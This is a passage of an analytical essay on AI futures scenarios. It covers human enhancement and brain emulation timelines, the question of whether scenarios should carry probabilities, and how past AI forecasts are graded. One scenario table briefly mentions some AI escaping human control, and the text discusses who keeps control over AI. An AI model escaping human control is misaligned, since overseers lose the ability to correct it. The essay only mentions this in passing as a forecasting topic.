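In most recent AI scenarios, people do not become more intelligent. None of the Centre for Future Generations' nine conditions or the Government Office for Science's six drivers concerns human ability. The AI Futures Model includes the help that engineers get from AI, but not enhancements to the engineers themselves, such as better memory. Earlier futurists often treated human and machine intelligence as one subject, and some still do.

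### The tradition that joins them

Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wanted to improve people and their tools together. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) described a person at work as part of a system that also includes tools, language, methods and training. People solve hard problems by breaking them into small steps, and a new tool changes which steps they can take. He imagined a typewriter that printed specially coded characters, with a pen-like reader that could copy any line typed on that machine or one like it. Writers could rearrange old drafts quickly, which would let them follow more complicated trains of thought. They might then reorganise the rest of their work.

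An engineer with an AI agent is already enhanced by this definition, and coding uplift measures how much. The people in the present dispute all accept that kind of help as part of the scenario, but they disagree about whether to include changes to people themselves, through drugs, genes or implants.

Gordon and Helmer had not expected the idea of joining a brain to a computer, but two of their 1964 panels estimated when people would extend their intelligence by "direct electromechanical interaction" between the brain and a computing machine. The science panel's median was 2020, with the middle half of answers running from 1990 to "never". The automation panel's median was 2010, with a range from 1985 to 2600. The automation panel's median for a machine with an IQ above 150 was 1990, 20 years earlier than its median for joining brain and computer.

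Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers could achieve it, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could be linked to computers so closely that they counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which is a good reason to study them together. Vinge thought enhancing people was probably easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

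One of his proposals was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Such teams did well in the 2000s, when two amateurs with ordinary computers won a well-known open event. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Other kinds of work may develop differently, but the example shows that a human-computer team can lose its advantage within a few years.

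Kurzweil expects the partnership between humans and machines to last because he expects the two to merge. *The Singularity Is Near* describes microscopic machines that would link people's brains to computers. The non-biological part of people's thinking would eventually far exceed the biological part, so a trend in computing would also be a trend in human ability.

The same idea appears in The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018). In all three scenarios, AGI emerges in the 2030s and the world workforce is 6 billion in 2050, but enhancement reaches different people in each.

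| Scenario | Unemployed or between jobs in 2050 | Human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| *It's Complicated* | 1 billion | Many researchers try to merge minds with machines so that people can evolve alongside AI. Hackers can break into links between brains. |
| *Political/Economic Turmoil* | 2 billion | Richer, augmented people draw away from poorer "naturals", while some AI escapes human control. |
| *If Humans Were Free* | 1 billion | Anyone who wants intelligence aids can have them, and people see them as the only way to keep up with AI. |

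The second and third stories could involve the same technology and differ only in who receives it. A scenario that assumes human abilities are fixed would miss that difference. But the third story works only if enhancement improves about as fast as AI does, and critics doubt that it can.

### What enhanced people could change

Enhanced scientists might build advanced AI sooner, or find ways to control it that other people would have missed. A scenario writer who leaves them out could misjudge both when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The effect would depend on how many enhanced scientists there were and where they worked, since a few hundred at one AI company could matter more than a million spread across the economy.

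Enhancement could also change who keeps control. Barrett and Baum thought enhanced people might keep up with an AI that improved slowly. Vinge had hoped that enhancement would be clearly safer than AI, but he gave up that hope. An early reader of his paper pointed out that enhancement could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

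A scenario that treats "humans remain in control" as a good ending has to say which humans it means, even if implants arrive long after the AI. I find this the hardest argument to dismiss for including human enhancement in the same scenario. Suppose a treaty requires a human to approve every use of a powerful weapon, and the official who does this has an implant through which an AI suggests each decision. Kurzweil might say that a human is still in charge, while someone who wants people to stay as they are might say that humanity has already lost control.

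### How long each route takes

The main argument against including human enhancement in the same scenario as AI is that it is slower than AI development. Implants for healthy people need years of trials, and a child whose parents selected an embryo for intelligence still has to grow up. Meanwhile, AI developers release better models every few months.

The implants that researchers have tested so far mostly restore lost abilities. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who could barely speak because of the nerve disease ALS. They placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech, and a computer turned his attempts to talk into text at about 32 words a minute, with about 97% of the words correct. The computer chose from 125,000 words, so each word carried at most about 17 bits of information, and the device transmitted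 at most about 9 bits a second. By the same measure, ordinary speech at 150 words a minute carries up to 42. The device helped this patient a great deal, but a healthy person could communicate faster by talking. Vinge had thought that a link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, though surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely.

Embryo selection is closer to ordinary medicine, but its effects are small. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic predictors could raise that figure, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

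The next table starts at the end of 2026 and compares three routes to human enhancement with three dates for advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development. In *AI 2040*, a deal delays superintelligence until 2040. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put AGI at 2050, assuming the panel eventually agrees that it exists. These are different achievements, so the columns show only whether enhanced people would arrive in time to influence each one. The time each route takes is an assumption: one year to spread better tools and training, ten years for a memory implant that healthy people can buy, and about 26 years for a selected embryo to become a 25-year-old researcher.

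| Route | First effects | AI in 2027 | AI in 2040 | AI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and training | 2027 | Same year | 13 years before | 23 years before |
| Memory implant | 2036 | 9 years after | 4 years before | 14 years before |
| Embryo selection | 2052 | 25 years after | 12 years after | 2 years after |

Ten years for the implant may be optimistic. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, was founded in 2016 and first put its device into a person in January 2024. That person was paralysed, and regulators will probably accept more risk for paralysed patients than for healthy customers.

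On the short timeline, only tools and training can affect how people build advanced AI. Implants become relevant if AI develops slowly or governments delay it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has argued for using the time gained to make people smarter. Embryo selection would come too late for all three dates, but the panel's median expert gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, which leaves a 25% chance that it won't have arrived by then, again assuming agreement. A planner who accepts that forecast should keep embryo selection in at least one long scenario.

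AI could also shorten the delays, though not the time a child takes to grow up. Suppose the ten years for an implant consist of six years of research and four of following patients, and AI makes research ten times faster from the end of 2027. The remaining five years of research would take six months, and the implant would be ready in mid-2032, four and a half years early. However fast the research became, the implant could not arrive before the end of 2031 unless regulators accepted shorter trials.

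### Brain emulation as three trajectories in one

Whole brain emulation sits between the two subjects, because the result is software but the process starts with a person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the work into three capabilities:

- **Scanning:** technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to show the connections between cells.
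- **Translation:** software traces the cells and connections, and researchers work out how each behaves.
- **Simulation:** a computer runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

An emulation can't run until all three are ready, so its date depends on whichever is ready last. If each independently had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of an emulation by then would be one in eight.

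Sandberg and Bostrom also needed to know how much of the brain's detail to copy. A programmer can imitate an old computer by reproducing its bits and ignoring its electric currents. They assumed that brains also have a level below which the details stop mattering, and said emulation would be infeasible if no such level existed. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most experts placed it between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. The table gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time, which varies by decades depending on the level chosen.

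| Level of detail | Calculations per second | If prices fall as for supercomputers | If prices fall as for ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemistry within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

With a budget of $1 billion, the date in the first row becomes 2008 on the faster trend or 2023 on the slower one. The slower trend has been closer, since the American supercomputer Frontier reached 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

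Which capability matures last could matter more to society than when brain emulation arrives. If computing power comes last, researchers will emulate mice, then cats, then monkeys, and people will have years to prepare. If an understanding of how neurons behave comes last, computers will already be cheap, and researchers could move quickly from simple animals to people. If the only obstacle is slow scanning, a government or company could get ahead by spending more.

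Suppose translation is ready only in 2055, and a model of spiking neurons is detailed enough to emulate a brain. On the slower trend, $1 million would have bought one emulation in 2042. By 2055 it would buy about 100, or one that ran 100 times faster than a person. Vinge called such a fast but otherwise ordinary mind "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, if sped up, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

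### Hanson's society of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that emulations already work and that companies can copy them cheaply, then uses standard economics to work out what follows. If a copy of a good engineer costs $2 an hour to run and the wage is $20, owners of computers will keep making copies until competition brings the wage close to $2. People with ordinary bodies could not live on that, so they would need income from property or investments. Training would cost much less per worker, since one emulation could study for ten years and a million copies could use what it had learned. Factories could produce workers as fast as they produced computers, and Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or so.

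Hanson's scenario is one of the few in which a reader can trace nearly every feature of the society to a stated assumption. The most important assumption is that emulations come before other AI of similar ability. If other AI came first, employers would have little reason to hire emulations. Wages might still fall for the reason Hanson gives, but his chapters on how copied people would live, mate and organise themselves would no longer apply.

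### Where emulation stands

Brain mapping has advanced a long way since 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains and have imaged the whole brains of several young zebrafish. The largest human sample mapped in similar detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked 104 of them. A complete human map would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

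The cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for a tiny worm, whose map appeared in 1986, to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To bring the total below $10 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall almost another thousandfold, which would take until the late 2070s at the average pace since 1986. Human neurons are also larger and harder to trace than a fish's. But the average doesn't show the effect of new AI methods, which have cut some important tracing errors to a tenth or less.

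A wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly a connection acts or how a cell will respond. Zanichelli and colleagues call this problem unsolved and say that researchers rarely have both a wiring diagram and a record of activity from the same animal. Google Research has since released a preliminary dataset of both from one young zebrafish, as reported in *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. Recording every neuron may remain physically impractical in brains as large as a mouse's, so researchers would have to learn the rules linking wiring to activity from small animals and apply them to large ones.

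In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the most likely obstacles to brain emulation. If understanding neurons is now the harder problem, emulation is more likely to arrive suddenly than they thought, though probably not soon. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined an existing model of about 140,000 neurons to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from brain to body, but the team used only a handful and set the strength of their effects by hand.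 Separate software, trained to imitate walking flies, moved the legs. The model's vision had little effect on its behaviour, and it largely lacked learning and internal states such as hunger.

By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, an emulation has to reproduce both behaviour and its internal causes. Eon's brain model attempts this in a simplified form, but the leg software does not. That shortcut may matter more than it seems, because a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, shows that local circuits in the body handle much of the control, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed that an emulation would need the brain and only some parts of the body.

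### Evidence that would change minds

If healthy people with an implant solve hard problems better than similar people who use the same AI through a screen, those who leave enhancement out of the scenario should reconsider. A comparison with people who have no AI would show only that AI is useful. They should also reconsider if AI shortens the whole path from laboratory to patient. Faster brain mapping is some evidence of this, but stronger evidence would be regulators approving devices after much shorter trials because they trusted an AI's predictions of harm.

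The case for including enhancement weakens if AI-only research teams begin to match teams that combine people and AI, as happened in chess. Enhanced researchers might then have no work that needed them. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that powerful AI could speed up work on brain emulation but would also remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for doing it. Emulation might therefore become possible just as investors lost interest. Enhancement would still matter to people who wanted it for themselves, so it could affect how a scenario ends even if it had no effect on earlier events.

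Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a test for brain emulation that would be hard to pass by imitation. Researchers would train an animal before scanning its brain, then check whether the emulation had kept the training. If a fly had learned to avoid a particular smell, its emulation should avoid it too, while an untrained fly's emulation should not.

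## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A planner might keep embryo selection in a long scenario because one panel gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive after 2065. Many scenario builders would not have supplied such a probability. Some doubt that anyone can put a number on these events, and others worry that a number would draw attention away from the futures that most need planning.

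### Three policies on odds

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to take each scenario seriously as a distinct possibility and study the decisions that lead to it, without ranking the scenarios.

The AI Futures Project took the opposite view with *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their goal as "predictive accuracy", though they compare the task to predicting how a third world war would go. They publish probability distributions for the main milestones separately from the story, and argue that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. Lifland accepts in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague account is more likely to be true, but he thinks specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each is unlikely.

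Sarma and colleagues at RAND want officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and then plan for the scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. They consider the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates a strong signal, and any particular date a weak one. They add that plans for inconvenient futures often help in easier ones.

All these organisations use probability, because calling a future plausible means judging that its chance is above some minimum. The Centre discarded combinations that it thought fell below that minimum. The organisations disagree about whether to tell readers how probable each remaining future is.

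### Why detail makes a story less likely but more convincing

A story comes true only if every step in it does. If the steps are *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, the chance of the whole story is:

P(*E*₁) × P(*E*₂|*E*₁) × … × P(*E*ₙ|*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ₋₁)

If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The odds against it are about eight to one, even if a reader finds every step convincing.

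| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a less detailed one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Almost everyone avoided it when told only Linda's age and sex.

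They then tested scenarios in 1982 on 245 Canadian students and 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Each person estimated the chance that an event would happen in 1983. Half saw the event alone, and half saw it with a possible cause. The figures are geometric means of these estimates.

| Who answered | Event | Alone | With a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (cause: Russia invades Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
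| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: oil prices rise dramatically) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (cause: an earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the forecasters had no reason to read "suspension" as suspension without an invasion, because each group saw only one version. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the forecasters picked from nine categories and the gap in the diplomatic question was only a third of a percentage point. The experiment does not show how much a reader would misjudge a ten-step story about more likely events.

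A causal link between events seems to account for much of the error. In another experiment, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with another man's age, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of the two occurring together. Scenario writers link events causally to explain them, so a well-constructed scenario can make the bias worse.

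To check whether people simply understand "probable" to mean "believable", the psychologists offered students a bet that did not mention probability. The students chose which sequence of colours would come up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option added an extra roll to the front of another, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. Of the 125 students who played for money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

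Asking for frequencies greatly reduces the error. A scenario team could therefore ask, "Of 100 futures in which China steals the leading model, in how many does Washington take over the company?"

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour success over failure. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, but it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. Suppose a treaty on AI has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. A writer working year by year will find it natural for the treaty to survive each time, yet it has about a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years.

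### How imagining more futures inflates their odds

The conjunction fallacy concerns a single story, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what happens when experts imagine many. He had political experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's total for Canada was 158%.

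Psychologists call this unpacking. "Canada breaks up" is abstract until someone divides it into cases, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Atlantic provinces try to stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each case is vivid enough to seem possible, and the expert loses sight of the others. The experts also raised the odds of events that then did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. The worst affected were "foxes" working on their own speciality. Foxes are open-minded experts who usually forecast better than colleagues with one big theory.

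Historical judgement has the same weakness. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), found that the more effort experts put into imagining how history might have gone differently, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many alternatives.

Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% after a scenario exercise does not remove the distortion the exercise caused. Suppose an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays together and a 30% chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, the figures are 78% and 80%, a total of 158%. Dividing both by 1.58 gives 49% and 51%, so the chance of a break-up has risen from 30% to 51% without any new evidence. A team that wants probabilities should collect them before it writes the stories, and ask the experts to explain any later change.

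Opponents of assigning probabilities can fairly conclude that a scenario workshop is a bad place to produce them. But Tetlock could detect the inflation in the experts' probabilities only because they gave numbers. They might have been just as confused if they had called every outcome "a real possibility", but the confusion would have gone unnoticed.

### Whether one story can stand for many

A futurist who writes a ten-step story can reply that nobody expects every detail to come true. China might steal a different model in a different month, and the race would continue much as before. On this view, the story represents a family of similar futures, and the probability should apply to the whole family.

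Allowing for substitute events can raise a scenario's probability a great deal. Suppose each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening, and whenever one fails there is a 50% chance that some other event has the same effect. Each stage then succeeds 90% of the time, and the chance of reaching the scenario's ending rises from 11% to 35%.

The reply works only if scenario writers define the family of futures beforehand. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock and his co-authors describe how forecasters defend predictions that seem to have failed by saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Scenario writers can easily use both defences if they leave the family undefined, because they can decide later which futures belong to it.

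The Centre's yes-or-no conditions could supply a definition. For example, 24 of the 210 surviving combinations share its typical setting for conflict between the United States and China: automated AI research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. A forecaster could estimate the chance that all three conditions occur together without judging the rest of the story, and an outsider could later check whether they did.

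### Leaving the odds to the reader

Readers who are given no probabilities will usually supply their own. The phrase "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on context. A minister who reads five scenarios of equal length may give each a 20% chance or dismiss the most dramatic one as extreme.

The Centre estimated each scenario's scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best result in 2024 was 0.75. For the end of 2025, the Centre gave Take-off, its fastest scenario, a score of 1.21. That was also the median forecast on Metaculus, so on this measure forecasters expected what the Centre presented as its most extreme scenario. This match on one benchmark in one year does not make the rest of Take-off likely, but policymakers would have read the scenarios differently if the main text had included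 it.

Sceptics' deeper objection is that probabilities make no sense for events that happen only once. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) traces this doubt to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. The usual answer is that every event is unique in some way, so the objection would also rule out forecasts that people find useful, such as the chance that a particular leader loses office.

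Others accept the idea of attaching probabilities but distrust precise numbers. Jeffrey Friedman, in *Value of Precision*, notes that some foreign policy analysts think numbers make guesses look more rigorous than they are and encourage overconfidence. He and his colleagues rounded hundreds of thousands of geopolitical forecasts to the broad categories that analysts express in words, and accuracy consistently fell, so the extra detail contained real information. However, those questions had clear answers within a fairly short time, and nobody can run the same test on forecasts of superintelligence.

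Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, points to a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months without converging. A team that wanted to publish odds would have had to choose one group's estimate or print both, and two conflicting estimates would still tell a reader more than none.

Planners can often make a decision without a precise probability. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage in one scenario, it is worth buying when that scenario has more than a 5% chance. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% can therefore agree to buy it. RAND's approach works well when preparation costs much less than the harm it would prevent. It works less well when a policy helps in some scenarios and hurts in others. Convergence Analysis, which favours scenario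 planning, accepts that planners must then decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

### How a most likely year became a median

People can still misread odds that are published. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing *AI 2027*, but it had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The team considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of work and change few of its lessons. They kept 2027, which was still close to the most likely year, and explained the difference in a footnote.

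Readers nevertheless mistook the year in the title for the authors' central estimate. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website explaining the difference, "to prevent misunderstandings".

The most likely year in a forecast can differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly across later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. AI forecasts often have this shape because progress can be decades slower than expected but only a few years faster.

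Confusing a forecaster's most likely year with their median also distorts reports of how forecasts change. Sarma and colleagues write that Kokotajlo's forecast moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. If 2030 is his median, the matching earlier figure is 2028, and his forecast moved by two years, not three. After newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* reported on the AI Futures Project's changing dates, the project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained "substantial errors", and listed most likely years and medians separately. It also changed the default dates on its model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's, which are earlier.

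A writer working forwards through a story can make a related mistake by always picking the likeliest duration for each step. Suppose there are ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking six. Picking the likelier duration every time gives a total of ten months, which has a 0.6% chance of happening. The most likely total is 30 months, because about four of the ten steps will probably be slow. Simulations like those of the AI Futures Model avoid this error by drawing each duration from its whole range.

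### Forecasting the branches instead of the story

Some researchers would leave probabilities out of scenarios and use the scenarios to find questions worth forecasting. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning partly for this purpose. Sarma and colleagues argue that the questions should be conditional, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns nothing about whether a given policy would change that chance.

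The theft of an AI model in *AI 2027* could produce a question in this way:

1. **Find a step on which the story turns.** The theft is one, because it later makes a pause look dangerous.
2. **Write a condition and an outcome that outsiders can check.** "If Congress makes a security standard for leading AI companies law by the end of 2027, will the US government publicly accuse China of stealing a leading model by the end of 2029?"
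3. **Ask for the chance with and without the condition.** Forecasters might answer 15% with the law and 25% without it.
4. **Return to the scenarios as events settle the questions.** If Congress passes the law, the team revises the paths that assumed weak security.

The ten-point difference may not be the effect of the law. Congress might act because spies had already broken into several companies. Forecasters could then reasonably give theft a higher chance with the law than without it, even if the law helped prevent it. The team could reduce this problem by asking forecasters to compare a bill that passes by one vote with a bill that fails by one vote, since the two worlds would otherwise be much alike.

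Scenarios with many branches need many such questions, and AI has made forecasts easy to produce. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 a year earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best models have probably also caught up with superforecasters on a separate test. A team could now put hundreds of questions to good bots for each scenario and ask human experts only about those on which the bots disagree.

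Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do well on conditional ones, and many conditional forecasts can never be scored because their conditions are never met. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, a team would need about 300 questions to get 30 scored forecasts.

### A study that could settle the dispute

The sides disagree about what odds do to readers, and researchers could test that directly. They would recruit several hundred officials and give them real planning problems whose outcomes will be known within two years, such as how to divide a budget for cyber defence. They would assign the officials at random to four groups:

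| | Without odds | With odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Without stories** | A plain briefing | A briefing with forecasts |
| **With stories** | Contrasting scenarios | The same scenarios with probabilities |

Before and after reading, every official would privately estimate the chance of each outcome and divide the budget. After two years, the researchers would score the estimates and work out how well each budget would have suited what happened. They would need dozens of separate problems, because a single surprise could make any group's judgment look good by luck.

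If the Centre is right, officials who see probabilities will neglect the less likely futures, and their budgets will do badly when one of those futures happens. If the AI Futures Project is right, officials who see only stories will differ widely in how likely they think each future is, give probabilities that add up to well over 100%, and spend too much on the most vivid threat. A fifth group could test the compromise by receiving the scenarios with conditional forecasts.

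The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run, is a partial precedent. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that it trained some forecasters in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios, in less than an hour a year. The scenario training also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, so it did not test scenarios without probabilities. The proposed study would test them, but only for events two years away. Someone who thinks probabilities become meaningless over longer periods could accept the study's results and still leave probabilities out of a scenario for 2050.

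## How past scenarios compare with what happened

Several scenarios about AI describe years that have already arrived, and people have graded the scenarios against what happened. The grades vary widely, even for the same scenario, because graders choose different claims to check and read them more or less strictly.

### Turning a story into a score

A grader has to break a story into claims before judging it. A careful one would go through four steps:

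1. **List every claim that events could contradict.** Graders who pick claims afterwards tend to remember the striking successes.
2. **Decide what would count as right.** "The hype is building" could fit almost any year. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and sets out what evidence would reverse each verdict.
3. **Rate how surprising each claim was.** Anyone can score well by predicting what everybody already expects.
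4. **Compare the forecasts with a simple rule,** such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue".

For the third step, Arb Research, which has graded futurists such as Isaac Asimov, gives each claim 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, then multiplies the two scores. This method rewards insight but also recklessness. A forecaster who makes only the hardest claims and gets 40% of them right averages 4 points (0.4 × 2 × 5), while one who repeats the expert consensus, rated 2 for difficulty, and is right 95% of the time averages 3.8 (0.95 × 2 × 2).

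The fourth step can completely change a verdict. Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last two columns show how far off the median forecast was and how far off a forecast of no change would have been.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
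| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, but it was much more accurate than assuming no change. The forecast about public concern was less accurate than assuming no change, even though it looks close.

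Forecasts with probabilities allow a finer measure, the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

For dated events, graders can also calculate the pace of progress relative to the prediction. If a scenario places an event 10 years ahead and it takes 20, progress was at 50% of the predicted pace. A yes-or-no grade would treat that event the same as one that never happened.

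### The 1964 panel on automation and intelligence

Gordon and Helmer's panel on automation estimated when about two dozen developments would occur. The table lists six that concern machine or human intelligence, with the panel's approximate median dates.

| Development | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shops connect directly to banks to check credit | Mid-1970s | Card companies automated these checks in the 1970s, and most shops followed in the 1980s. |
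| Office automation displaces a quarter of the workforce | Mid-1970s | It did not. |
| Machines translate with correct grammar | Late 1970s | Crude systems existed by then, but fluent translation took until the late 2010s. |
| Robots are in wide use for household and other services | Late 1980s | Robot vacuum cleaners became common only after 2000, and most housework still has no robot. |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | No machine could read and answer such a test well until the 2020s. |
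| People extend their intelligence by linking brain and computer | 2010 | Implants mostly restore lost abilities. |

The panel's most accurate forecast was for the item that needed only wires and record-keeping. Its forecasts for items that required machines to understand language or move around a house were decades too early. If machines reached the IQ standard in about 2025, progress that the panel expected to take 26 years took 61, or about 43% of the expected pace. Six hand-picked items are not enough to estimate the whole study's hit rate, but the panel's dates were too early for nearly all of them.

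In RAND's own, more favorable review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) writes that many of the predictions came true, including automated translators. This ignores the predicted dates, and almost any technological forecast will look good if it is judged late enough. Bauman also reports that the experts underestimated how fast the world population would grow. They expected it to reach 8 billion by 2100, but it had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020.

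### Armstrong and Sotala's collection, and Kurzweil's books

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and predictions whose dates had already passed resembled those whose dates were still to come. Armstrong and Sotala also found no evidence for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from old age.

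Armstrong and Sotala's evidence cannot show when human-level AI will arrive, though many readers took it to mean that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Someone who predicts "20 years" every year will eventually be right. Their sample also came from public statements, which people who expect AI soon have more reason to make. The study gives good reason to distrust a forecaster's confidence or credentials, but not to think that the next predicted date will also be wrong.

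Kurzweil made enough predictions for graders to study him alone. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes 2009 and 2019 in detail. Armstrong split the material on 2009 into 172 statements, and volunteers judged about as many true as false. In 2010, Kurzweil graded his own list of 147 predictions and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Later, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements about 2019 and called more than half outright false.

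The gap between Kurzweil's grade and the volunteers' comes largely from phrases such as "commonly used", which the volunteers had to interpret for themselves. Many of the 172 statements also depend on each other, so they provide far fewer than 172 separate tests. Grading against a strict deadline also doesn't show how late a prediction was. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would routinely use telephones that translate speech. If this became true in about 2015, ten years of expected progress took 16 years, which is 63% of the expected pace.

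Neither count includes his most important prediction, human-level machine intelligence by 2029, which isn't due yet. In 1999, most AI researchers thought that date was far too early, but many forecasters now consider it reasonable. The failure of half his predictions for 2009 was therefore a poor reason to dismiss this one.

### What the 2021 essay got right

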